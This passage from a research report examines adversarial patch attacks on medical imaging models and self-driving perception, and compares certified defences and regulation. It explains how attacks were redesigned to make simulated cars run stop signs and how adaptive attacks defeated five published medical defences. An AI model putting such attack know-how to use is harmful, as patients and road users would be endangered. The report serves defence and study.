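Review by the clinician also fails when the clinician is the attacker. The dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' example wants the model to call a harmless mole malignant and has no reason to correct the diagnosis. Only an insurer or another doctor could catch that error.

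### Systems that decide alone

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. According to Healio's *FDA allows marketing of IDx-DR artificial intelligence device for diabetic retinopathy detection* (2018), it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician having to interpret the results. It either refers patients with more than mild disease to an eye specialist or advises the others to "rescreen in 12 months", according to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018).

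By 2026, several products could act alone on at least some images:

- **Retinal photographs.** The trade magazine Retinal Physician lists three systems with FDA clearance: LumineticsCore (the current name of IDx-DR), EyeArt and Aeye-DS. Grzybowski and Jin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union*, count 13 certified systems in the EU, though some are only semi-autonomous.
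- **Chest X-rays.** ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received EU clearance in 2022 to read X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. A company description on DOTmed says that it identifies normal X-rays.
- **Mammograms.** In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist, and that the company's main study tested a different way of using the software.

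Vara says that screening programmes will not adopt the autonomous mode immediately, although it is certified. Much new software still only advises clinicians. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review.

In all these autonomous systems, whether anyone is likely to catch an error depends on its direction. If an attack makes a healthy image look diseased to the model, a specialist sees the patient or a radiologist reads the image. If it makes a diseased image look normal, the process may end without either review. The physical attack on skin-cancer apps mostly caused this second, more dangerous kind of error, though those apps are different software from the systems described here.

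The next screening offers another chance to find the disease. Repeat screening is needed even without an attacker, because the software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy in the trial behind the 2018 authorisation and so missed about one in eight. But a sticker left on the clinic's camera could spoil the next photograph as well.

Monitoring may catch a universal attack, which affects many patients, but is much less likely to catch a targeted one. Vara tracks each site's cancer detection rate and how often it recalls patients for more tests, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures move outside set limits. Suppose a site screens 5,000 women a month and normally recalls 150. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 12. An attack that suppressed a third of the recalls would lower it to 100, well outside the normal variation, but an attack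 on one patient would lower it to 149 and go unnoticed.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Most research on road signs counts the frames in which a detector misses the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether the car would then fail to stop. They tested five combinations of three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four detectors. They printed full-size stop signs, filmed them from the driving lane from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often each detector missed the sign. They then used a driving simulator that randomly dropped detections at those rates. The simulated car used typical tracking, planning and control software and drove at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

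The attacks hid the stop sign 5% to 71% of the time, averaged over distance. But the car never ran the sign in any test where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one.

The 71% figure for RP2 against YOLO v2 mostly reflects the detector's inability to detect distant signs. It averages nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector never found even an unaltered sign. In the four nearer bands, the detector missed the altered sign 35% of the time on average and the unaltered one 24% of the time, so the attack added only 11 percentage points.

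Tracking also protected the car. A tracker predicts where an object should appear in the next frame from its earlier positions, then matches new detections to that prediction. It typically starts following an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after a longer run of misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software drops an object after six missed frames, while one research system waits for 40. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, its chance of hiding the sign throughout a particular run of six frames would be 53% (0.9⁶), compared with 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) for a run of 40.

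The attack can make the car run the stop sign only if the tracker has no record of the sign when the car reaches its minimum braking distance, about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. The SIB attack failed to do this against YOLO v3, which still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks. They optimised the patterns only for the distances that matter, from where the detector can first see the sign to the braking distance. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes used in optimisation. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with size s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. For a car travelling at a steady speed v with a camera that takes η frames a second, the number of frames per unit of size is

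F′ = η·L·f / (v·s²)

Frames with the sign about 50 pixels wide are therefore four times as common as frames with it about 100 pixels wide. The earlier attacks treated all sizes as equally common. The table shows how often the simulated car ran the stop sign, and each figure is based on ten runs.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
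| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The share of frames in which the attack hid the sign rose much less, from 41–71% to 62–88%. Where along the road an attack works can matter more than how often it works. Higher speed helps the attacker because the car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

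The original attacks also succeeded under some conditions. With gentler braking at 35 miles per hour, the original FTE attack made the car drive through the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs before the redesign and 82% after it. The researchers added the T-shirt pattern to real video digitally, so those figures don't account for the effects of printing or creased fabric.

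The simulator may also have overstated how well the car copes with missed detections, because it dropped each detection independently, whereas real misses tend to come in runs. But the redesigned attacks had the advantage of full access to the detector. Attacks can be much less effective without it, as shown by the later test of commercial cars, where most failed.

### Other sensors and the driver

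The simulated car relied on its camera to find signs and pedestrians. Many self-driving cars also use radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Sensor fusion combines their data with the camera's. A flat printed pattern does not change a person's shape, so a pedestrian the camera misses still reflects the laser pulses. Lidar is less help with a stop sign, because it can detect a flat plate on a pole without reading it.

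The benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose a patch makes the camera miss a pedestrian 80% of the time, while lidar independently misses 5%. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it fails to brake 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, of the time. If it brakes only when both agree, it fails 1 − (0.2 × 0.95), or 81%, of the time. But requiring agreement also prevents braking for objects that are not there, including those a patch creates. To fool both sensors, an attacker would probably have to change the object's shape as well as its surface, much as the baggage attack needed metal instead of ink.

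In a car that only assists with driving, the driver is supposed to catch mistakes, and people can still see a stop sign that has stickers on it. But the driver has little time to react. At 35 miles per hour, a car needs about 36 metres to stop at the lower of the two braking rates that Wang and colleagues tested, and about 20 metres at the higher rate. A driver who waits to see whether the car starts braking gently therefore has about 16 metres, or about one second, to notice that it hasn't and brake hard.

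### Many frames or more time

A car travelling at 25 miles per hour takes about four seconds to reach a sign 45 metres away. At 20 frames a second, its camera captures about 80 images in that time, whereas a skin-cancer app may judge a mole from one. Extra images help most when the errors in them have different causes. A tracker can compensate for a few frames spoiled by glare, but a patch stuck to a sign is in every frame, and the redesigned attacks worked over most of the distance that mattered.

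Medical imaging can provide repeated views too. A mammogram usually includes two views of each breast, and many patients have earlier scans. Someone who alters one file may leave the other view unchanged, and a radiologist or program comparing the two could detect the conflict. A sticker on the camera lens also could not change photographs already in the archive.

Clinicians have more time than a car does to catch an error, but the extra time helps only if the result gives someone a reason to look again. A false "normal" does not, so the disease may progress before anyone checks again. A car has only seconds, but its tracking software checks every frame automatically.

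## Defences against patches and whether they suit medical images

Clinicians and surrounding software miss some errors, so researchers have also tried to make the models harder to fool. Some train a model on attacked images, some try to find and remove the patch, and others build classifiers whose answers a small patch provably cannot change. These certified defences have made the most progress. On everyday photographs, a leading one lowers accuracy on unattacked images by about one percentage point and guarantees the right answer on 62% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. But it works by hiding parts of the image, so it is much less suited to an X-ray with one small nodule than to a photograph of a dog.

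### Training on attacked images

At each step of adversarial training, a program attacks the current version of the model, then adjusts the weights so that the model does better on both the original and the attacked images. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, trained a CT model this way by minimising

α · L(x, y) + (1 − α) · L(x′, y)

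Here x is the original image, x′ is the attacked version and y is the correct answer. L measures the model's error, and the researchers set α to 0.5 so that both images counted equally. The program has to compute new attacks as the model changes. When the researchers retrained the model on attacked images prepared in advance, it did not become more robust.

One study tested adversarial training on a model that assesses image quality and does not diagnose patients. The model looks for faint cylinders, 3 to 7 mm across, in scans of a plastic test object, to help hospitals choose a low radiation dose that still gives usable images. An attack that searches for the smallest effective perturbation succeeded 52% of the time before the training and 7% afterwards. Performance on unaltered scans did not change significantly.

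The 7% may understate the remaining weakness. This kind of attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so it would normally succeed almost every time on an undefended model. Its 52% success rate suggests it missed many perturbations that would have worked. At its most effective strength, a simpler single-step attack still succeeded about 60% of the time on the retrained model.

Balli and colleagues tested faint noise, and resistance to small changes across an image may not protect a model from a large change in one area. To prepare a model for patches, a developer would have to compute patches of many sizes and in many positions during training, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

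### Finding and removing the patch

Computed patches often contain dense, sharply changing patterns, which software can try to detect and then blur or blank out before the image reaches the model. Other programs reject an image if they detect unusual activity inside the model. Removal can work well when the developer knows what to look for, as when researchers cropped surgical ink out of skin photographs. But an attacker can look for a pattern that the software does not recognise. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, report that a new attack reduced the accuracy of the leading practical patch defence on ImageNet to 14%.

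Medical defences have had the same problem. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt five published defences against faint noise. They first confirmed that each performed about as well as its developers had reported, then designed attacks that took each defence into account. The table shows accuracy on the classification tasks.

| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Attack designed for the defence |
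|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual features | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4.0% |
| Several networks averaged | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3.0% |
| Extra layers meant to resist noise | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training and a detector | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training and a detector | Retinal scan | 99.0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

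The attacks were often simple. The detector in the first row measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal images, using a formula that made the attack numerically unstable. The researchers replaced the formula with the plain distance from the centre of the normal features, and images that passed this simpler check also passed the real detector. They fooled the group of networks by computing a perturbation for each network separately and averaging the results. This worked even though the group had also undergone adversarial training.

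The noise remover failed even though the attacker had no access to the target model. The researchers trained their own copies of the defended network and attacked those instead.

Two of the defences were tested with substitute networks because the original designs performed poorly on the available data, so they might have done somewhat better in their original form. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust any defence that its developers have tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, including the detectors that Ma and colleagues found to be very accurate on medical images.

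### A guarantee from counting votes

Levine and Feizi's defence, derandomised smoothing, runs a classifier on one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, with everything else blanked out, so it does not need to find the patch. A band can start at any column, wrapping round at the edge, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes. The label with the most votes is the final prediction.

A patch can change a vote only if it overlaps the band. Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and starts at column a. A band s pixels wide that starts at column b covers columns b to b + s − 1, so it touches the patch when b lies between a − s + 1 and a + m − 1. The number of bands that touch the patch is therefore

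Δ = (a + m − 1) − (a − s + 1) + 1 = m + s − 1

With 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1, or 50. In the worst case, all 50 of these bands had voted for the leading label and the patch makes them all vote for the runner-up. The leader loses 50 votes and the runner-up gains 50, so the gap shrinks by 100. If n₁ and n₂ are the two labels' votes before the attack, the leader is certain to win when

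n₁ − n₂ > 2(m + s − 1) = 100

A result of 150 votes to 40 is therefore safe, because the margin is 110. A result of 140 to 50 has a margin of only 90, so the proof does not cover it, although there may be no patch that would overturn it.

This argument does not depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker computed it, so the guarantee holds against any single patch up to the assumed size. A larger patch, or a second patch elsewhere in the image, can break it.

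The main drawback is lower accuracy, because an object is hard to recognise from a strip about a twelfth of the image's width. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, reduced this loss by using vision transformers, which can leave out the blank parts of the image. They also widened the strips to 37 pixels. A patch then affects more votes, but each vote is more likely to be right. Clean accuracy rose by about four points and certified accuracy hardly changed.

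### A filter in front of the votes

Khanal and colleagues combined smoothing with patch removal in Filtered-ViT. Before the voting begins, a filter replaces each pixel with a typical colour from its surroundings. Formally, it picks the colour z that minimises

sum over nearby pixels j of wⱼ · ‖z − xⱼ‖

where xⱼ is the colour of pixel j. The weight wⱼ is larger for pixels that are close by, similar in colour, or in parts of the image that the model's attention map marks as important. The filter does this for squares 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and blends the three results.

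With four patches on an ImageNet photograph, each covering 1% of the image, Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 46.3% and a clean accuracy of 79.8%. Salman and colleagues' defence had a robust accuracy of 31.2% and a clean accuracy of 63.3% in the same test. With a single patch covering the same total area (4%), the two defences had similar robust accuracy, at 36.7% for Filtered-ViT and 35.3% for Salman and colleagues' defence.

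Filtered-ViT's clean accuracy ranges from 67.5% to 85.1% depending on the number and size of the patches, which is puzzling because clean images contain no patches. Khanal and colleagues also define clean accuracy by the share of partly blanked images that the model classifies correctly, so their figures may not be comparable with the usual accuracy on whole images.

They calculate robust accuracy with the margin rule from derandomised smoothing, but the proof behind that rule does not cover their filter. The proof requires most votes to come from bands that the patch cannot influence. A filter that computes each pixel from only the surrounding 7×7-pixel square would nearly preserve this property. It could spread a patch's influence by 3 pixels on each side, so a 32-pixel patch would act like a 38-pixel one. The patch would then affect 56 votes instead of 50, and the required margin would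 rise from 100 to 112.

The attention map removes this limit because a transformer's attention can depend on the whole image. A patch in one corner can change the filter's weights anywhere and might affect all 224 votes, so no margin is large enough to guarantee the result. Khanal and colleagues also tested the filter without attention, which lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 48.3%. That version might make a proof possible, provided no other part of the system passes information from the whole image to the separate votes.

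The position of the patches also matters, and Khanal and colleagues put all of them in the corners. If the bands are vertical and wrap round the image, four 22-pixel patches in the corners occupy 44 adjacent columns and affect 62 votes. The same patches could affect 160 votes if they were spread across the image. A guarantee would then require the leading class to have a margin of more than 320 votes, which is impossible with 224. The 46.3% is therefore best read as the result of one test, with no guarantee against four patches in other places.

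On the two medical images with natural artefacts described earlier, Filtered-ViT made far fewer errors than the ordinary transformer, but it was still wrong about one of them in most trials. Its error rate was 36% on the image with the pacemaker, against 74% for the ordinary transformer, and 58% on the brain MRI with the dark spot, against 85%.

A useful filter also has to preserve signs of real disease. One that faded every dark spot would reduce false reports of bleeding but also hide real bleeds. Khanal and colleagues warn that ordinary median filters can blur diagnostic details, but they report no test of their own filter on a set of scans with real masses or bleeds. Their two cases are only early evidence that defences against patches also help with natural artefacts.

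### Hiding the patch with two masks

*PatchCleanser* describes a defence that lets the classifier see most of the image at once. It hides parts of the image with blank squares, or masks, arranged so that at least one would completely cover any patch up to a chosen size. The standard version uses 36 masks in a 6-by-6 grid.

1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
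2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer, keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all of these two-mask answers match the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The proof applies to any clean image that the classifier gets right under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, one of the masks hides the patch completely. The masked image is then identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier gets it right. The 36 answers in the first step therefore cannot all be wrong.

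A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second step either, because one of the added masks hides the patch and produces the right answer, which breaks the agreement. If the majority answer is wrong, the mask that hides the patch gives the right answer in the minority. It gives the same answer whatever second mask the program adds, so the second step returns that answer and the defence is correct in every case.

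To certify an image, a developer only has to test the 36 single masks and the 630 pairs of different masks on a labelled, unattacked copy. The table compares results on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy without the defence | Clean accuracy with it | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, 19-pixel bands | 76.1% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Salman and colleagues, 37-pixel bands | 81.8% | 73.2% | 38.2% |
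| *PatchCleanser* | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

These figures also allow a better estimate of when a defence is worth having. The simple cost model described earlier assumed that a robust model does as well on attacked images as on others. If certified accuracy r replaces that assumption, and every attack still fools the undefended model, a defence that costs z points of clean accuracy breaks even when attackers supply a share of the inputs equal to

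p = z / (z + r)

That is about 1.4% for *PatchCleanser* and 18% for Salman and colleagues' defence. These figures are slightly pessimistic, because the defences will also classify some uncertified images correctly. Both figures are also based on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful.

The defence is slow, at about 0.67 seconds per image in its most accurate setting. That would rarely matter in a clinic, though it could in a car. A more serious limitation is that the developer must choose the largest patch to defend against. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. The discs that Finlayson and colleagues used on medical images were about 90 pixels wide. Masks large enough to cover them would be 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image.

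Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a smaller test on 500 images, it was 68.2% against one square patch covering 1% of the image. It fell to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area, and to 45.8% against two such squares.

### Newer certificates

A chest X-ray model often has to report several findings at once, which these defences do not handle directly. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to each. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects, the defence lowered the clean average precision from 91.1% to 85.3% and guaranteed a score of 44.9% under attack. Average precision rewards a model for finding the labels that are present without adding false ones. The drop in clean score was much larger than on ImageNet, perhaps because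 objects in crowded scenes are smaller and easier for a mask to hide. Chest X-rays could have the same problem.

Certified accuracy is also of little use to a hospital assessing a particular image, because researchers measure it on clean test images and an image arriving at a clinic may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) describes a masking defence that can issue a certificate for such an image.

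MRCert relies on the fact that, if an image contains one patch, changing only the patched area could restore the clean original. If no change to any one area of that size could alter the defence's answer, the answer must be the same as for the original. Ordinary double masking cannot show this, because its masks disagree by design when a patch has changed the model's answer, and the test for a certificate then fails. MRCert instead looks for one mask that hides the existing patch, then checks that three further masks, in any combination of positions, never change the answer.

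MRCert was tested on 500 ImageNet photographs attacked with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. Among the photographs where the patch fooled the undefended model, MRCert gave the right answer with a certificate for 35.1%. With 32-pixel patches, the figure was 24.8%. The defence in *PatchCURE* (2023), which can apply double masking to a network's intermediate features as well as to the image, certified none of these photographs, though it classified slightly more of the patched photographs correctly overall than MRCert did.

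A certificate could help a clinic decide which images a person needs to check. It would not mean the diagnosis is right, because the model may have been wrong about the clean image too.

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, took a different approach in November. They try to prove that an existing network is safe, without adding masks or votes. Checking every patch position separately is slow, so they divide the image into groups of pixels and replace all the positions with a single condition:

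sum over groups g of ‖x_g − x*_g‖ ≤ kε

Here x*_g and x_g are the original and altered pixels in group g, k is the number of groups the attacker may change, and ε limits the change to each. Every attack they consider meets this condition, so a proof that covers all images meeting it also covers those attacks. The condition also allows some other changes, so the method may fail to certify a network that is safe.

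The method certified 91% of 100 test images on one adversarially trained network, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. But that network had only two hidden layers of 20 units and classified handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The attacker could change only one fixed group of four pixels, by a limited amount, and had to cause one particular wrong answer. On a larger network without adversarial training, two older methods certified 84%, against 69% for this one. The method is far from ready for a medical image with 150,000 values and a patch of any colour.

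### When the lesion is smaller than the patch

The certified defences from Jacob, Levine, Salman, Zhou and their colleagues were all tested on everyday images, as was double masking. In most of those images, the object is large enough to recognise even when part of it is missing, but a diagnosis from a medical image can depend on one small spot, which may be in the missing part.

On an X-ray covering 40 cm of the chest, a lung nodule 1.8 cm wide is about 10 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. With derandomised smoothing using bands 19 pixels wide, only 28 of the 224 bands (10 + 19 − 1) contain any part of the nodule. If it is the only sign of disease, the other 196 bands look healthy and the classifier votes "healthy" on them. The defence then classifies the patient as healthy even though nobody has attacked the image.

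Double masking also fails on the same X-ray, though less obviously. Defending against a 32-pixel patch with 36 masks requires each mask to be 64 pixels wide, or about 11 cm on the patient. Most of the masks leave the nodule visible, and the model classifies the image as diseased. But the masks must be placed so that at least one hides any patch up to 32 pixels wide, which means at least one also hides the nodule, and the model then classifies the image as healthy.

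The program treats "healthy" as a minority answer and adds the second masks. The nodule stays hidden, so every two-mask answer is also "healthy", and the program returns it, turning a correct diagnosis into a missed one. This would happen with every image whose only sign of disease fits behind a mask, while images of healthy patients would be unaffected. The problem could be hard to see in the overall accuracy if few patients in the test set were ill.

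With more masks, each one can be smaller, but never smaller than the patch. Higher resolution does not help either if the patch covers the same share of the image.

A better algorithm could avoid some of these mistakes on clean images, but no defence can guarantee the right answer in every case against a patch large enough to cover a nodule. If two X-rays are identical except for a small nodule in one, and an attacker puts the same patch over that spot in both, the images become identical. Any classifier must then give them the same answer, which is wrong for one of the patients.

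How much masking interferes with diagnosis depends on the disease. A mole may fill much of a skin photograph, and diabetic retinopathy often leaves many marks across the retina, so some evidence would usually remain visible. The same masks could completely hide a single nodule or a small bleed. Developers could measure the difference without computing any attacks by applying pairs of masks to labelled scans and recording the results separately for small and large lesions.

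Some masking defences do no more than raise an alarm when the model gives different answers for differently masked copies of an image. *PatchCleanser* reports a certified rate of 74.3% for one such defence, Minority Reports, counting an alarm as a success. An attacker can set off the alarm at will, which could leave a driverless car without an answer, but a clinic can send the image to a radiologist.

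For the patient with the small nodule, the predictions under different masks would differ even without an attack, and the alarm would send the image to someone who could see the nodule. The approach would still miss a patch that covered the nodule with a perfect imitation of healthy tissue, but a radiologist would probably miss such a forgery too.

### Signing images at capture

Levy and colleagues recommend protecting the file instead of relying on defences inside the model. Hospitals usually control a scan from capture until the software analyses it, an advantage over the makers of cars or spam filters, who have to accept whatever input arrives.

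The scanner computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and encrypts it with a private key to produce a digital signature. The diagnostic software uses the matching public key to recover the original hash, computes a new one from the file it received, and compares the two. A hash alone gives less protection because someone who can edit the scan may also be able to replace the stored hash, whereas they would need the scanner's private key to produce a valid signature.

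A digital signature from the scanner, which the standard format for medical scans already allows, exposes faint noise and patches as well as forged tumours, without reducing diagnostic accuracy. It works only if the receiving software checks the signature and the attacker does not control the scanner or its key. Legitimate changes such as resizing or compression also change the hash, so the software has to check the original file first.

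Like the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier, a signature cannot reveal a patch that was already in the scene or on the lens. It therefore does not protect against a dishonest doctor who marks the patient's skin before taking the photograph.

Signing therefore works much better for chest X-rays and CT, where editing the file is the most practical attack, than for skin and eye photography, where an attacker can reach the lens. A simple physical check may protect those cameras better. A lens sticker tints roughly the same parts of every picture, so staff might notice it by photographing a plain white card.

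## What medical-device and vehicle rules require developers to test

As of December 2026, neither US nor EU law requires a developer to show that a medical image model or a car's vision system can withstand adversarial patches before it goes on sale. The rules in force cover cybersecurity more generally. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, but its requirements on them don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. None of the main texts sets a minimum accuracy under adversarial attack.

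In the United States, the binding rule for medical devices is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA advises manufacturers on what to submit in its final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), and its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The EU's rule on adversarial examples is Article 15(5) of the AI Act. For vehicles, the main texts are UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, and ISO/PAS 8800, an industry specification on AI safety.

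| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US medical devices) | Binding | A plan for handling vulnerabilities, secure development processes and a list of software components |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation | An analysis of threats, and security tests that include unexpected inputs |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft recommendation | An account of risks specific to AI, including adversarial inputs |
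| AI Act, Article 15(5) (EU medical devices) | Binding from August 2028 | Measures against adversarial examples, "where appropriate" |
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicles) | Binding in the EU and some other countries | A risk assessment, and tests of the security measures the manufacturer has chosen |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (vehicles) | Voluntary | A reasoned argument, with evidence, that the AI is safe enough |

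### Binding US law on connected devices

Section 524B applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA considers a device with a USB port able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never intended it to go online, so most diagnostic imaging software probably qualifies.

The law has applied to new submissions since March 2023. It covers a device authorised earlier, such as IDx-DR in 2018, only when the manufacturer makes a change that requires a new submission.

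The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. It must also list the device's software components. None of these duties refers to AI or specifies a test.

The FDA clears most AI devices for the US market because it finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, but it can still reject one that it considers insecure. In the guidance's example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The FDA might ask for more performance data and would probably reject the software if the data were inadequate. A reviewer concerned about patches could presumably ask for an adversarial test in the same way, but the guidance contains no instruction to do so.

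### Security tests that a vulnerable model could pass

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance mentions AI only once, to say that its general security objectives also apply to devices containing AI. It does not mention adversarial examples, but some of its advice fits them well.

The FDA says manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data on its way to the device, which is the access needed for a digital attack. They should also judge a threat by how easily someone could exploit it, because the FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. A manufacturer therefore could not dismiss patches merely because nobody has documented a real case. Raff and colleagues' cost model, by contrast, depends on the share of inputs that come from attackers.

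The guidance also warns that a software fault may be acceptable when it occurs occasionally but much more serious if an attacker can trigger it continuously. Goodfellow made a similar point about errors that an attacker can find and repeat.

The recommended tests are less suited to adversarial patches. They include robustness tests, penetration tests (in which testers try to break into the system) and fuzz tests (which check how the software handles malformed or unexpected data). But a patched X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, so software could handle every corrupted file correctly and still misdiagnose the patient.

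Tests with random noise could be just as misleading. In the pathology experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, random noise did almost no damage, while a computed pattern of the same strength did a great deal. A useful test would have to search for the worst input, as an attacker would. Penetration testers could do this. The FDA recommends that their reports describe their methods, independence and findings, but its guidance leaves the choice of methods open, so a tester could examine only the network and passwords.

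The FDA's advice on updates has a similar gap. It lists algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections among those generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and manufacturers can submit less security documentation for them. This could be a mistake for an image model, because retraining can change how the model responds to a patch without changing the software's structure or connections. Rodriguez and colleagues found large differences in robustness between training runs of the same network.

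### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance is more specific. Its list of threats includes model evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to deceive a model, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists seven AI risks that manufacturers of connected devices should address in their submissions, including evasion, data poisoning (tampering with training data), model theft and gradual loss of performance.

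A manufacturer could address evasion by testing its model against patches, or by arguing that hospital security and review by a radiologist make the risk acceptable. Naming evasion as a risk does not establish which approach the FDA would accept.

The draft's advice on validation may be more useful for ordinary artefacts than for computed patches. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as appropriate to the risk. Surgical ink is clearly foreseeable on a skin photograph, so a manufacturer following this advice would have good reason to run a test like Winkler and colleagues'. A computed patch is harder to call foreseeable, unless the manufacturer already accepts that someone might attack the device.

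The draft also covers how doctors and software perform together. For software that assists a radiologist, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares radiologists working with and without the software. The FDA's framework would allow developers to add some attacked images to such a study, though the FDA does not suggest it. This would show how often radiologists catch the resulting errors, which nobody has measured for patches.

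Manufacturers should also tell the FDA which pretrained networks they used and what data those networks were trained on. Reviewers could then see whether a product shares its pretraining with public models. Bortsova and colleagues found that shared pretraining could make attacks transfer much better from one model to another.

The FDA has not yet finalised this draft, which would not be binding even in its final form. The agency put the document on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. The FDA also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which could matter for the vision-language models that written instructions can mislead.

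Manufacturers can already use a voluntary industry document, AAMI CR515:2025. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes it as detailed guidance on threat modelling for devices that use machine learning. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a device and how.

No published summary of an authorised medical imaging device appears to include results from tests with adversarial images. Some manufacturers may have run such tests without publishing the results, since they need not publish the security reports they send to the FDA. Hospitals and outside researchers therefore cannot tell an untested product from one that did well.

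Professional guidelines, such as those the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine issued in 2026, can influence what hospitals ask of their suppliers, but they cannot require developers to test a product before selling it.

### Adversarial examples in the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Both patches and faint noise fit this description.

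EU law treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, which covers most diagnostic imaging software. Until the new duties for high-risk devices start, these products come under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to manage information-security risks but does not mention adversarial examples.

An amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for AI embedded in regulated products as 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The National Law Review includes medical devices in this group. The law also creates a relief mechanism for particular sectors, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so the duties on medical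 devices could still change.

An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to stand-alone systems that control access to essential services. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare benefits. If a public insurer used an image model to approve treatment, much as Finlayson and colleagues predicted, the duty to address adversarial examples could apply sooner than it would for a hospital's diagnostic software.

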